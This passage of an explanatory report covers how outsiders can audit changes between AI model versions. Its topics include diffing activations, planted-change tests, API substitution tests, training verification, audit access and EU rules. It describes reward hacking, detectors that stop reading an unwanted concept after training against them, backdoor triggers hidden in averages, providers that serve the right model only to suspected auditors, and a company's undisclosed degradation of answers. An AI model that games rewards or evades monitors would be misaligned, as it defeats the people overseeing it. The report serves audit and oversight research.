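| Halfway snapshot | 23% | No significant change |
| Original model | 8% | Agreement with mistaken customers has tripled |
| The retailer's previous chatbot, from another supplier | 30% | The model is less sycophantic than the one it replaces |

With 1,000 conversations per version, chance alone often produces a 2-point gap, so the developer couldn't distinguish the first result from no change. The second gap is far too large to be due to chance.

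The same thing can happen gradually. If the developer instead reached 24% through eight monthly updates of 2 points each, and compared each update only with the one before, it could report "no significant change" every time. A record should therefore use at least two baselines: the version customers have now and the last version that someone outside the company examined. It should also give their dates, which Anthropic's comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do.

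Internal evidence also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The traces described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* were fainter when the baseline was the pretrained model instead of the chat model. A subtler change might have been hidden by the effects of chat training.

### Texts, layers and averages

The choice of texts can decide whether a list of changes is empty, as it did for the model that had unlearned Harry Potter. Where an investigator looks inside the model also matters. The Activation Difference Lens reads the middle layer because its developers expected the richest representations there. They found that the most informative token position varied between models, and for each model they reported the position with the largest share of relevant tokens. Reporting the best position is a fair way to show that a trace exists somewhere,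 but the best of five positions will look better than a typical one. If each position had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the five were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%.

The same researchers left one organism out of their chart of relevant tokens because coding words at the first position inflated its scores. They disclosed this in a note and put the full results in an appendix. Anyone who writes a change record should handle exclusions the same way.

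Ranking latents by their average change can hide rare triggers. For example, a latent might respond to a secret phrase that occurs in five of 10,000 texts. If fine-tuning raises the latent's value by 40 on those five texts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, its average rises by 0.02. A latent for exclamation marks that rises by 0.5 on every text would rank far above it, although the change in the secret-phrase latent is much more worrying. Publishing each latent's largest change alongside its average would reveal the large increase, provided the phrase appears in the texts.

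### Labels and cut-offs

A label may be accurate and still suggest the wrong conclusion. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between expressing a concept and relying on it. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A model that refuses a harmful request has to recognise the harm, so it relies on the concept without producing anything harmful. If a record states that a latent labelled "harmful requests" has become more active, the model could be refusing more often or complying more often. The record also needs the result of a steering or behavioural test to show which.

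A latent's label also depends partly on who writes it. Someone else might have labelled Claude Sonnet 4.5's latent for accommodating responses as sycophancy. A simple precaution is to have someone write the labels without knowing which latents rose or fell, and to publish the texts that activate each latent most.

A record can also mislead by listing only a fixed number of the largest changes. The toxic persona in OpenAI's study had the tenth-largest rise, so a top-five list would have omitted it, and a limit of ten is just as arbitrary. A better cut-off is the size of change that harmless retraining of the same model produces, even if that makes the list inconveniently long.

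Four plausible baselines, five sets of texts, three layers and two ways of summarising the values give 120 possible records of one update. If a latent for flattery appears in 90% of them, it is missing from the other 12. A developer who tries several versions and publishes the tidiest could omit this latent without writing anything false, and perhaps without noticing.

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering a trial's main outcomes before they see the results. A developer could likewise choose the baselines, layers, summaries and cut-offs before training ends, and label anything it adds later as exploratory. No developer appears to have published such a protocol for comparing snapshots.

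The texts are a partial exception, because a developer who knows them in advance can prepare for them. An auditor should choose at least some of them after the developer has settled on the final model. Outsiders already test models' behaviour in a similar way. Anthropic gives external evaluators different versions of a model, for example with and without harmlessness training, and uses their findings in its launch decisions. But those evaluators were assessing risks, not checking a list of what training had changed.

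### When a record has consequences

If a regulator required a new assessment whenever a record showed a large change, developers would save time and money by making changes look small. Even without any intent to deceive, a developer's release process could make the record less reliable.

Suppose the developer trains ten candidate versions of the friendlier model, all more sycophantic than the original by the same amount. Its method has a 5% chance of missing this change in each candidate, independently of the others. The chance that it misses the change in at least one candidate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the release board picks the candidate with the cleanest record, the chance that the released model's record misses the change rises from 5% to about 40%, even if nobody cheats. The record should therefore include the results for every candidate, and the developer should run a further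 method only after choosing one.

Training directly against a measure puts more pressure on it. Fel and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, study a kind of training that minimises

L = R + λω

R is the error on the ordinary task, ω measures how strongly a detector reads an unwanted concept, such as sycophancy, in the model's activations, and λ sets how much ω counts. The developer hopes that ω will fall because the model has become less sycophantic. But ω also falls if the detector stops reading sycophancy correctly, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target.

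In experiments on image classifiers, medical imaging and language models with up to 32 billion weights, the training substantially reduced the targeted behaviours and preserved performance on the task. Whether the detector stayed reliable depended on how the training used it. In one experiment, the unwanted behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. When training could adjust the internal computation behind the detector's score, the model cheated less, but the original detector became much worse at recognising cheating. It remained largely reliable when the score only determined which answers to reward.

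A new detector of the same simple kind, fitted after training, could recover the concept in most settings. In some of the image experiments, though, simple detectors could no longer read the concept but a more flexible one could. Fel and colleagues therefore propose five levels of monitoring to distinguish a concept that one detector can no longer find from one that is no longer in the layer.

Some researchers use the word "circumvention" when training causes a detector to stop working. They avoid the more common word "obfuscation" because it suggests an intention to conceal, whereas training just makes whatever changes lower the loss. An auditor who finds that a detector has stopped working therefore can't infer that the developer or the model was trying to hide something.

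*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a model with a billion weights. When the researchers used internal detectors to choose which of two answers the model should prefer, toxicity remained detectable after training, and the signal may even have become stronger. Training that used the detectors more directly did not have this advantage. This is consistent with Fel and colleagues' finding about rewards. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether their model had stopped representing toxic content or merely stopped writing it, and toxicity is easier to see in a model's output than deception.

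If a record shows that the sycophancy reading fell by half, the drop is hard to interpret without knowing whether and how the developer trained against that reading. Developers should disclose this and report the results from a newly fitted detector. They should also reserve at least one method that they don't use in training or in choosing between candidates.

The reserved method should be of a different kind from the others. In the toxicity study, several detectors together did only marginally better than one. Combining different kinds of methods is more promising, because on backdoored models they failed against different kinds of evasion. Researchers have tried combining methods on model organisms, but no commercial release has yet kept one method back for the record. Doing so would also help with unintended pressures, such as when a developer mixes ordinary text into the training data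 and the traces fade.

### Planting changes to test the method

A reader still needs to know whether the method would have found the kind of change that matters. Human experts could check each record, but Kempf and colleagues point out that this doesn't scale. An auditor can instead plant changes in a model, as the makers of model organisms do, and see whether the method reports them.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) plants known effects to test a different sort of audit, which looks for combinations of personal characteristics that affect a language model's answers in ways the separate characteristics don't predict. Its benchmark starts with real answers from three models, keeps their structure, and shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations by a known amount. Researchers can then count how many planted effects a method finds and how many of its reports are correct. The benchmark also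 includes versions with nothing planted, in which every report is a false alarm.

To keep the test impartial, some of the benchmark's data come from a procedure that doesn't use the statistical model behind one of the methods being tested. The same precaution would suit tests of change records. If an auditor planted a change by strengthening a latent from the developer's own dictionary, the change would be unusually easy to find with that dictionary, so ordinary fine-tuning on new examples would be a fairer way to plant it.

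For the retailer's model, the auditor could take 40 copies of the updated version. The auditor would fine-tune 20 of them to add a small extra habit, such as agreeing with customers who mention a lawyer, and give the other 20 harmless retraining. The developer would then run its whole procedure on all 40 without knowing which were which. If it found 15 of the 20 planted habits, the record could include a hit rate of 75% for changes of that kind and size. With so few copies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The 20 harmless copies would give a rough false-alarm rate.

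The test has to cover the whole procedure, including whoever reads the output, because the agent in *AuditBench* sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools.

Planted changes are the best tested of these safeguards, because research on model organisms depends on them. But researchers have used them to compare methods, not to check that the method behind a particular company's record is reliable. Even if that method found every planted change, this would show little about whether it can find side effects that nobody thought to plant. The auditor would also have to avoid planting changes through very narrow training, which leaves unrealistically clear traces.

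### Changes outside the compared weights

Even a flawless comparison of weights shows only part of the product customers use. The company also adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, and filters that inspect requests and replies. It may pass some requests to another model or steer the model's activations while it runs.

A record based on weights can miss differences between products. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so such a record would correctly show no difference between them. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safety filter intervened and the older Claude Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

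A system prompt can hide a change for the worse in the model itself. Anthropic found that the new model responded worse than earlier ones to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt in its own chat application, and said it was also working on the problem in training for future models. Companies that build their own services on the model write their own system prompts, so they would not automatically get this fix. Testing only the chat application would miss a change that those companies' customers might encounter.

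Routing can change a product after release. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5's biology filter stopped. Opus 5 now answers them, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Some biology questions therefore get answers from a different model than they did in June, whether or not Fable 5's weights have changed.

Switching models in the middle of a conversation also has side effects. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations with the filters and routing in place. Results became slightly worse on several measures because the model that took over was sometimes less well aligned than the one it replaced, though it was also less capable of helping with anything dangerous. The test is a useful precedent because Anthropic tested something close to what customers use.

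### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page *System Card*. On page 13, the company disclosed that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models, including designing specialised chips or the systems that run pretraining. Its stated reason was the risk of accelerating AI development. The other new safeguards handed requests to another model, but under these limits Fable 5 would still respond, less effectively, and the user would not be told.

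*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of that page, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The original named "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In another part of the passage, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic predicted minimal effects on the model's behaviour apart from the intended one.

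Prompt modification and steering leave the stored weights unchanged. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains new weights, but a company can keep them in a separate adapter and switch it on only for certain requests. A comparison of weights would include the adapter only if the company supplied it. The original card didn't commit Anthropic to any one of the three methods, so a reader could not tell which was in use.

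Testing the product would probably not have revealed the safeguards either. If a tester drew 1,000 requests at random from ordinary traffic, there would be a 74% chance that the safeguards affected none of them. The tester would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and would then have to recognise a weakened answer without a normal answer to compare it with. An auditor who knew what the safeguards covered could use far fewer requests.

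Critics objected immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes some who feared that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably or use it for research in the public interest. Others argued that a company willing to degrade some answers silently had made all its releases harder to trust. This second objection is more serious for a change record. Although the rate was only 0.03%, a user who got a disappointing answer about machine learning could not find out whether it was one of the degraded ones.

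Late on 10 June, Anthropic reversed the policy. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software developers using the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and called its original decision "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because people can probe it to find its limits. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower and stop fewer legitimate requests.

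That is a real advantage, but it only justifies keeping the details from users who might exploit them. Anthropic could have confidentially given an auditor the exact methods and the conditions that triggered them. It does deserve some credit, because outsiders learned about the safeguards from its own card rather than from an investigation.

The revised card has a changelog that mentions the replacement, which is good practice, but the card no longer names the three methods. A section on model welfare still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and discloses that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the original safeguards, on the grounds that it was no longer relevant. The footnote would be relevant to anyone investigating an answer Fable 5 gave in its first days,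 so a developer should keep every dated version of a record available.

Restrictions on this kind of work continue. In the Fable 5.1 tests it reported in September, Anthropic sent requests to Opus 5 when its filters blocked them for involving AI research and development.

A record for a product like this needs entries for each part that can change the answers:

| Part of the product | What the record should contain |
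|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | A hash of every file, and the conditions under which each adapter is active |
| System prompt | The changes in wording, and which versions of the product use it |
| Filters | The subjects they cover, and the share of requests they affect |
| Routing | Which model takes over, and whether the user finds out |
| Steering at run time | Its purpose, when it is active, and test results with and without it |

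Some of these details could help people evade a safeguard, so the public version might give only the purpose and approximate frequency while an auditor receives the rest. The auditor should also send some requests through an ordinary customer account, because the model a developer supplies for testing could lack the safeguards that customers get.

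## How could an outsider check that a record is true?

Even if the retailer's developer publishes a record with all of these safeguards, the retailer still has to trust that the record describes the model its customers are using, that the stated training produced this model, and that the developer computed the comparison correctly. An outsider can check each of these to some extent, but most of the checks need the developer's cooperation.

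### Hashes and signatures

A hash identifies a weights file reliably because nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer can compute the hash when training ends, write it in the record, and sign the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. A customer who receives the weights can recompute the hash to check whether the record describes that file.

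*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which the developer signs a list of claims about the training, including the versions of the datasets and scripts, the main settings and a checksum of the training logs. The developer uses Sigstore, a public service for signing software, and ties the claims to the finished model's hash.

A signature stops the developer from changing a claim later without detection, but the developer can also sign a false claim. Most customers of commercial models also have no file to hash, because they use the model through an API, the interface that connects their software to the developer's servers.

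### Secure hardware

Some chips have an enclave, an isolated area that protects a program and its data even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs the result with its own key. A customer can check that signature to learn which software is running. If the software also checks the hash of the weights before it answers, the customer learns which model produced the reply.

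Large models do not fit in one enclave, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's layers into blocks. While the model answers a request, the provider records hashes of the activations that pass between blocks. The customer later picks a block, and an enclave recomputes it and compares the results. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, rounding made results from honest runs differ so much that an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. A more precise format made the differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

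The hardware can also fail. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, warn that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. For similar reasons, *OVIG* (2026) treats attestation as important but incomplete.

### Testing the model behind an API

A customer without special hardware can test the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies from an API and from a reference copy of the model, then check whether the two sets could have the same source. For any two replies to the same prompt, they count the positions where the text matches. They average this count over pairs of API replies, pairs of reference replies and mixed pairs, and compute

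distance = API average + reference average − 2 × mixed average

If replies match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 across sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The distance should be close to zero for identical models. Shuffling the replies between the two sets many times shows how large a distance chance alone produces.

With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model a median of 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. This worked even when the fine-tuning was on code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

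The reference can also be the same API's replies from an earlier date. The retailer could save a few hundred replies each month and compare them with earlier ones to find out cheaply whether its supplier had changed the model without notice, but the comparison wouldn't show what had changed.

A positive result doesn't prove dishonesty. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because serving software varies. The test also did no better than chance when a provider sent only 20% of requests to a substitute. A provider can also cheat by using the right model only for requests it suspects are part of an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and needs only one reply to each.

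*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with both partial substitution and honest variation in settings. The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned reply and measures how improbable the model finds the text. The score is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the expected surprise of a reply is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, a reply with a surprise of 60 scores 4. Honest settings, such as how much randomness the provider allows, tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for a shared shift. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the replies.

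The researchers tried this with 200 requests per audit, which cost less than $0.16. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Detection rates were lowest, from 0% to 69%, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. That substitution is the most relevant to a change record, because a model and its update are usually very similar.

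API-TAIL also requires the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer or an auditor with access could run it. A test of this size would usually miss very rare changes, such as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

### Checking how the model was trained

Tests of descent between open-weight models can show that two models are related, but not what training separates them. The obvious way to check a training claim is to repeat the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. They propose a cheaper protocol:

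1. The developer hashes the training data and uses the hash to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Altering one example changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a convincing false history afterwards.
2. The developer saves snapshots at regular intervals during training.
3. The auditor receives the data, code and snapshots, and tests whether each snapshot has memorised the examples that supposedly came just before it.
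4. The auditor re-runs the training between any suspicious pair of snapshots and compares the result with the saved weights.

The memorisation test works because a model temporarily predicts recent training text better than similar text it has never seen. The auditor subtracts the model's error on a training example from its average error on unseen text. In honest runs, the difference usually peaks at the first snapshot after the model trains on that example.

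The main experiments used a model with 124 million weights, and the researchers found the same memorisation pattern in public snapshots of models with up to a billion weights. Checking 1% of the examples in each segment took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting re-runs. The tests detected runs spliced together from two histories, invented intermediate snapshots and missing data.

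Secretly added data is harder to find, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test for memorisation. Re-running a segment that contains the added data reveals it, but a modest amount in a few segments can go undetected, and a backdoor may need only a few examples. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model has written its answers. This is a serious gap for change records, because reinforcement learning is a large part of commercial post-training.

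### Why honest re-runs disagree

Re-running a segment rarely reproduces the weights exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over many training steps. An auditor who finds a mismatch can't easily tell whether cheating or rounding caused it.

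Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly across three types of chip, on small models with up to 117 million weights, by computing more precisely than necessary and then rounding. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the developer records which way it was rounded and the auditor rounds it the same way.

Exact agreement also makes it possible to settle disputes with little computation. If the developer and auditor each hash 1,024 snapshots, they can find the first one on which they disagree in about ten comparisons by halving the range each time. A judge then has to re-run only the interval between that snapshot and the previous one.

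Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and fixed the order of every operation, so anyone can replay any pretraining step of their 1.6-billion-weight model on an ordinary computer and get identical numbers. Training this way cost about five times as much as an optimised run. The researchers also published all the data and code, which a commercial developer would be unlikely to do.

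Other researchers accept small rounding differences or check only a sample of the steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the developer keep a signed log in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The system replays randomly chosen steps. It relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the logging program.

Jin and colleagues also apply their method of checking blocks to fine-tuning. The provider must submit its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will check. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random, the customer has about a 65% chance of detecting the tampering. If the provider tampers with only one block, the chance falls to 1%, so the customer should focus on blocks where a likely attack would have to appear, such as those that read in the training data.

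| Work | Largest language model tested | Type of training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | Pretraining | 1.3% of training compute, plus any re-runs |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | Fine-tuning | Extra precision and a log of rounding choices |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Pretraining | About 5 times an optimised run |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Training with a signed log | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
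| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | Fine-tuning | 11–28% more time at 14 billion weights |

Fine-tuning is the most promising case for a change record because it is short and the auditor can identify its starting point from the base model's hash. But Jin and colleagues assume that the customer supplies the training data. When the developer supplies the data, the auditor also has to read it, because a perfect replay of training on bad examples would pass every check.

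A zero-knowledge proof could keep the data and weights private, because it proves cryptographically that a computation gave a stated result without revealing anything else about the inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per training step for LoRA, so 1,000 steps would take roughly 5 to 9 hours. Checking the proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. Proving full fine-tuning of a large model is still far too slow.

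None of these systems has verified the reinforcement learning behind a large commercial model. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it is also an open problem to prove that a developer trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, especially without exposing private information.

### What an auditor needs to repeat the comparison

Checking a comparison is much easier than checking training, because most diffing methods only run the two models on some texts. The auditor needs snapshots of both models, the texts, the code, and a list of the layers and token positions used. For a crosscoder, the auditor also needs the trained crosscoder, because a newly trained one may find different latents. The developer therefore has to keep the old snapshot, even after withdrawing that model from sale.

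The auditor should then repeat the comparison on texts the developer hasn't seen. How much of this is possible depends on access:

| Access to both models | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Replies only | Compare replies, run diffing agents, test whether an API has changed |
| Logits for all tokens | Diff Mining, logit diff amplification |
| Activations, and the ability to alter them | Activation Difference Lens, natural language autoencoders, crosscoders, steering |
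| Weights | Singular directions, TRACE, fine-tuning a small share of the weights to expose hidden behaviour |
| Training data and logs | Replay training, train matched controls |

Each row generally adds to the ones above it. Auditors with internal access still need the model's ordinary replies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, for example, instructs its investigating agent to confirm every hypothesis by questioning both models.

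Giving an auditor access to logits alone is a useful compromise. For Diff Mining's 30,000 text positions and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each model produces about 3.8 billion logits, or roughly 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A developer could easily send a file of that size, but the auditor would have to trust that the logits came from the right model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible solution. The developer commits to its weights cryptographically before the auditor chooses a set of texts. The developer then computes a score on those texts, such as the model's average prediction error, and proves that the committed weights produced it. The score can also compare two committed versions of a model. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof applies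 to a rounded copy of the weights, and it doesn't show how the developer trained them. Nobody has yet used it for a method such as Diff Mining, which needs many more outputs than a single score.

### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than "black-box" access, which only lets an auditor send prompts and read replies. The evidence on diffing partly supports this. Behavioural methods often do as well as internal ones, but only an auditor with internal access can check a record's claims about latents.

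*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum and examines when an audit needs more. It argues for starting there because replies show how a system actually behaves and because weaker access carries fewer risks. A leaked file of weights would give a competitor or a criminal the whole model without the safeguards around it, and training data may contain personal information or trade secrets.

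A developer that supplies all the evidence also decides what to leave out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare this to companies checking their own homework. They accept that many details should remain confidential, and conclude that outside experts should examine those details privately and publish their findings.

An auditor can check a record without taking the weights away. In the simplest arrangement, a few members of the audit team work on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a more formal version for parties that distrust each other. The developer loads its snapshots and data onto a computing cluster that has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor holds only hashes of these files, which are enough to confirm that the cluster is using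 the right ones. The cluster then runs the auditor's tests. An enclave could do the same for smaller computations.

The developer would still want to inspect the auditor's code, because a test that prints enough activations could leak a lot about the model. For a change record, the output could be as short as a list of latents with their scores.

### Independent auditing in 2026

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain. The last column gives what Brundage and colleagues expected in January 2026.

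| Level | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, logits, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
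| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Even the lowest level would allow Diff Mining and amplification, if the model versions include the one from before the update. At level 2, auditors would also use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. Proof of training appears only at level 3. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

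The companies have since promised a different kind of access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

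On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which published the work on logit diff amplification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

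An evaluator with employee-like access could repeat a snapshot comparison and watch how the developer chooses what to report. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. He also fears that auditors who share an office with employees will find it hard to criticise them.

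Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. A company could reduce this problem for a change record by agreeing in advance which fields it may withhold. A latent's label might reveal a trade secret, but the number of latents that changed or the method's hit rate would be very unlikely to.

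The choice of auditors is also disputed. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. To limit financial conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and, from level 3, to take no payment from the companies they audit.

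Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. One such condition could be that the model still matches the hash in its change record, although even a trivial update would then invalidate the audit.

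## What do laws and regulators ask for when a model changes?

Lawmakers require a new assessment only for some changes, because requiring one for every new hash would make developers document even trivial updates. Some rules depend on how much computing power the change took, some on whether it affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the law, and some leave the developer to judge whether a change is substantial. Most existing rules require developers only to identify the model, describe how they trained it and report its test scores.

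### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for the products that companies build with them. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

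Article 53 of the Act requires the developer to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, training methods, main design choices, data and energy use. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also describe its evaluations, its adversarial testing and, where applicable, adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. A developer could meet these requirements by describing the training and the test results, without examining any activations.

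Few people would read the documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer gives it only on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them. Businesses that build on the model receive a separate document without asking. It covers the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, so the retailer could learn what the current model is for, but not how it differs from the previous version.

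Developers of freely licensed models with public weights don't have to write either document unless the model has systemic risk. Outsiders can still compare such a model's weights with those of the earlier version if the developer published both.

The Act doesn't specify when retraining produces a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this depend on who does the training. A model begins with its large pretraining run, and it remains the same model whatever the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. If the GPT-4o versions of spring 2025 came from one pretraining run, they would count as one model, however differently they behaved. The developer would have to update the documentation and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing those risks, but it would not have to start the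 compliance process again.

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's 2025 text. That date may be an error or refer to a newer version, so a developer should check which text is current before relying on its thresholds.

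### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard way to show that they comply. Signatories fill in a model documentation form, update it for new versions of the same model, and keep old forms for ten years after the model's release. The form includes a general description of the training stages and evidence of the model's origin, such as a hash if customers can download the model. An auditor could compare successive forms to see which entries the developer edited, but a change in the model's behaviour may not show up in them.

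For models with systemic risk, signatories also give the AI Office a safety and security report. They must update it when they have reason to believe their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's abilities or tendencies. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the changed model to customers. Each update includes a changelog explaining how and why the report changed.

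This is a stronger duty than keeping a form up to date, but it depends on the developer noticing the change. OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, so the company would have had little reason to update such a report. Comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning could alert a developer to a change its tests missed. The Code allows several kinds of evaluation, including work with model organisms, so a developer could include such a comparison in its report but doesn't have to.

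Developers that don't sign the Code must find another way to show that they comply. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including details of the modifications they have made throughout a model's life. Such a request could be the first time a regulator asks a developer for something like a change record.

### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a model differently when somebody other than its developer changes it. In its view, a business that modifies another company's model should take on a developer's legal duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

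Suppose the retailer downloads an open model with 70 billion weights, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The retailer then does the friendliness training itself on 3 million tokens. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens.

| Training | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
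| Friendliness training | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00002% |

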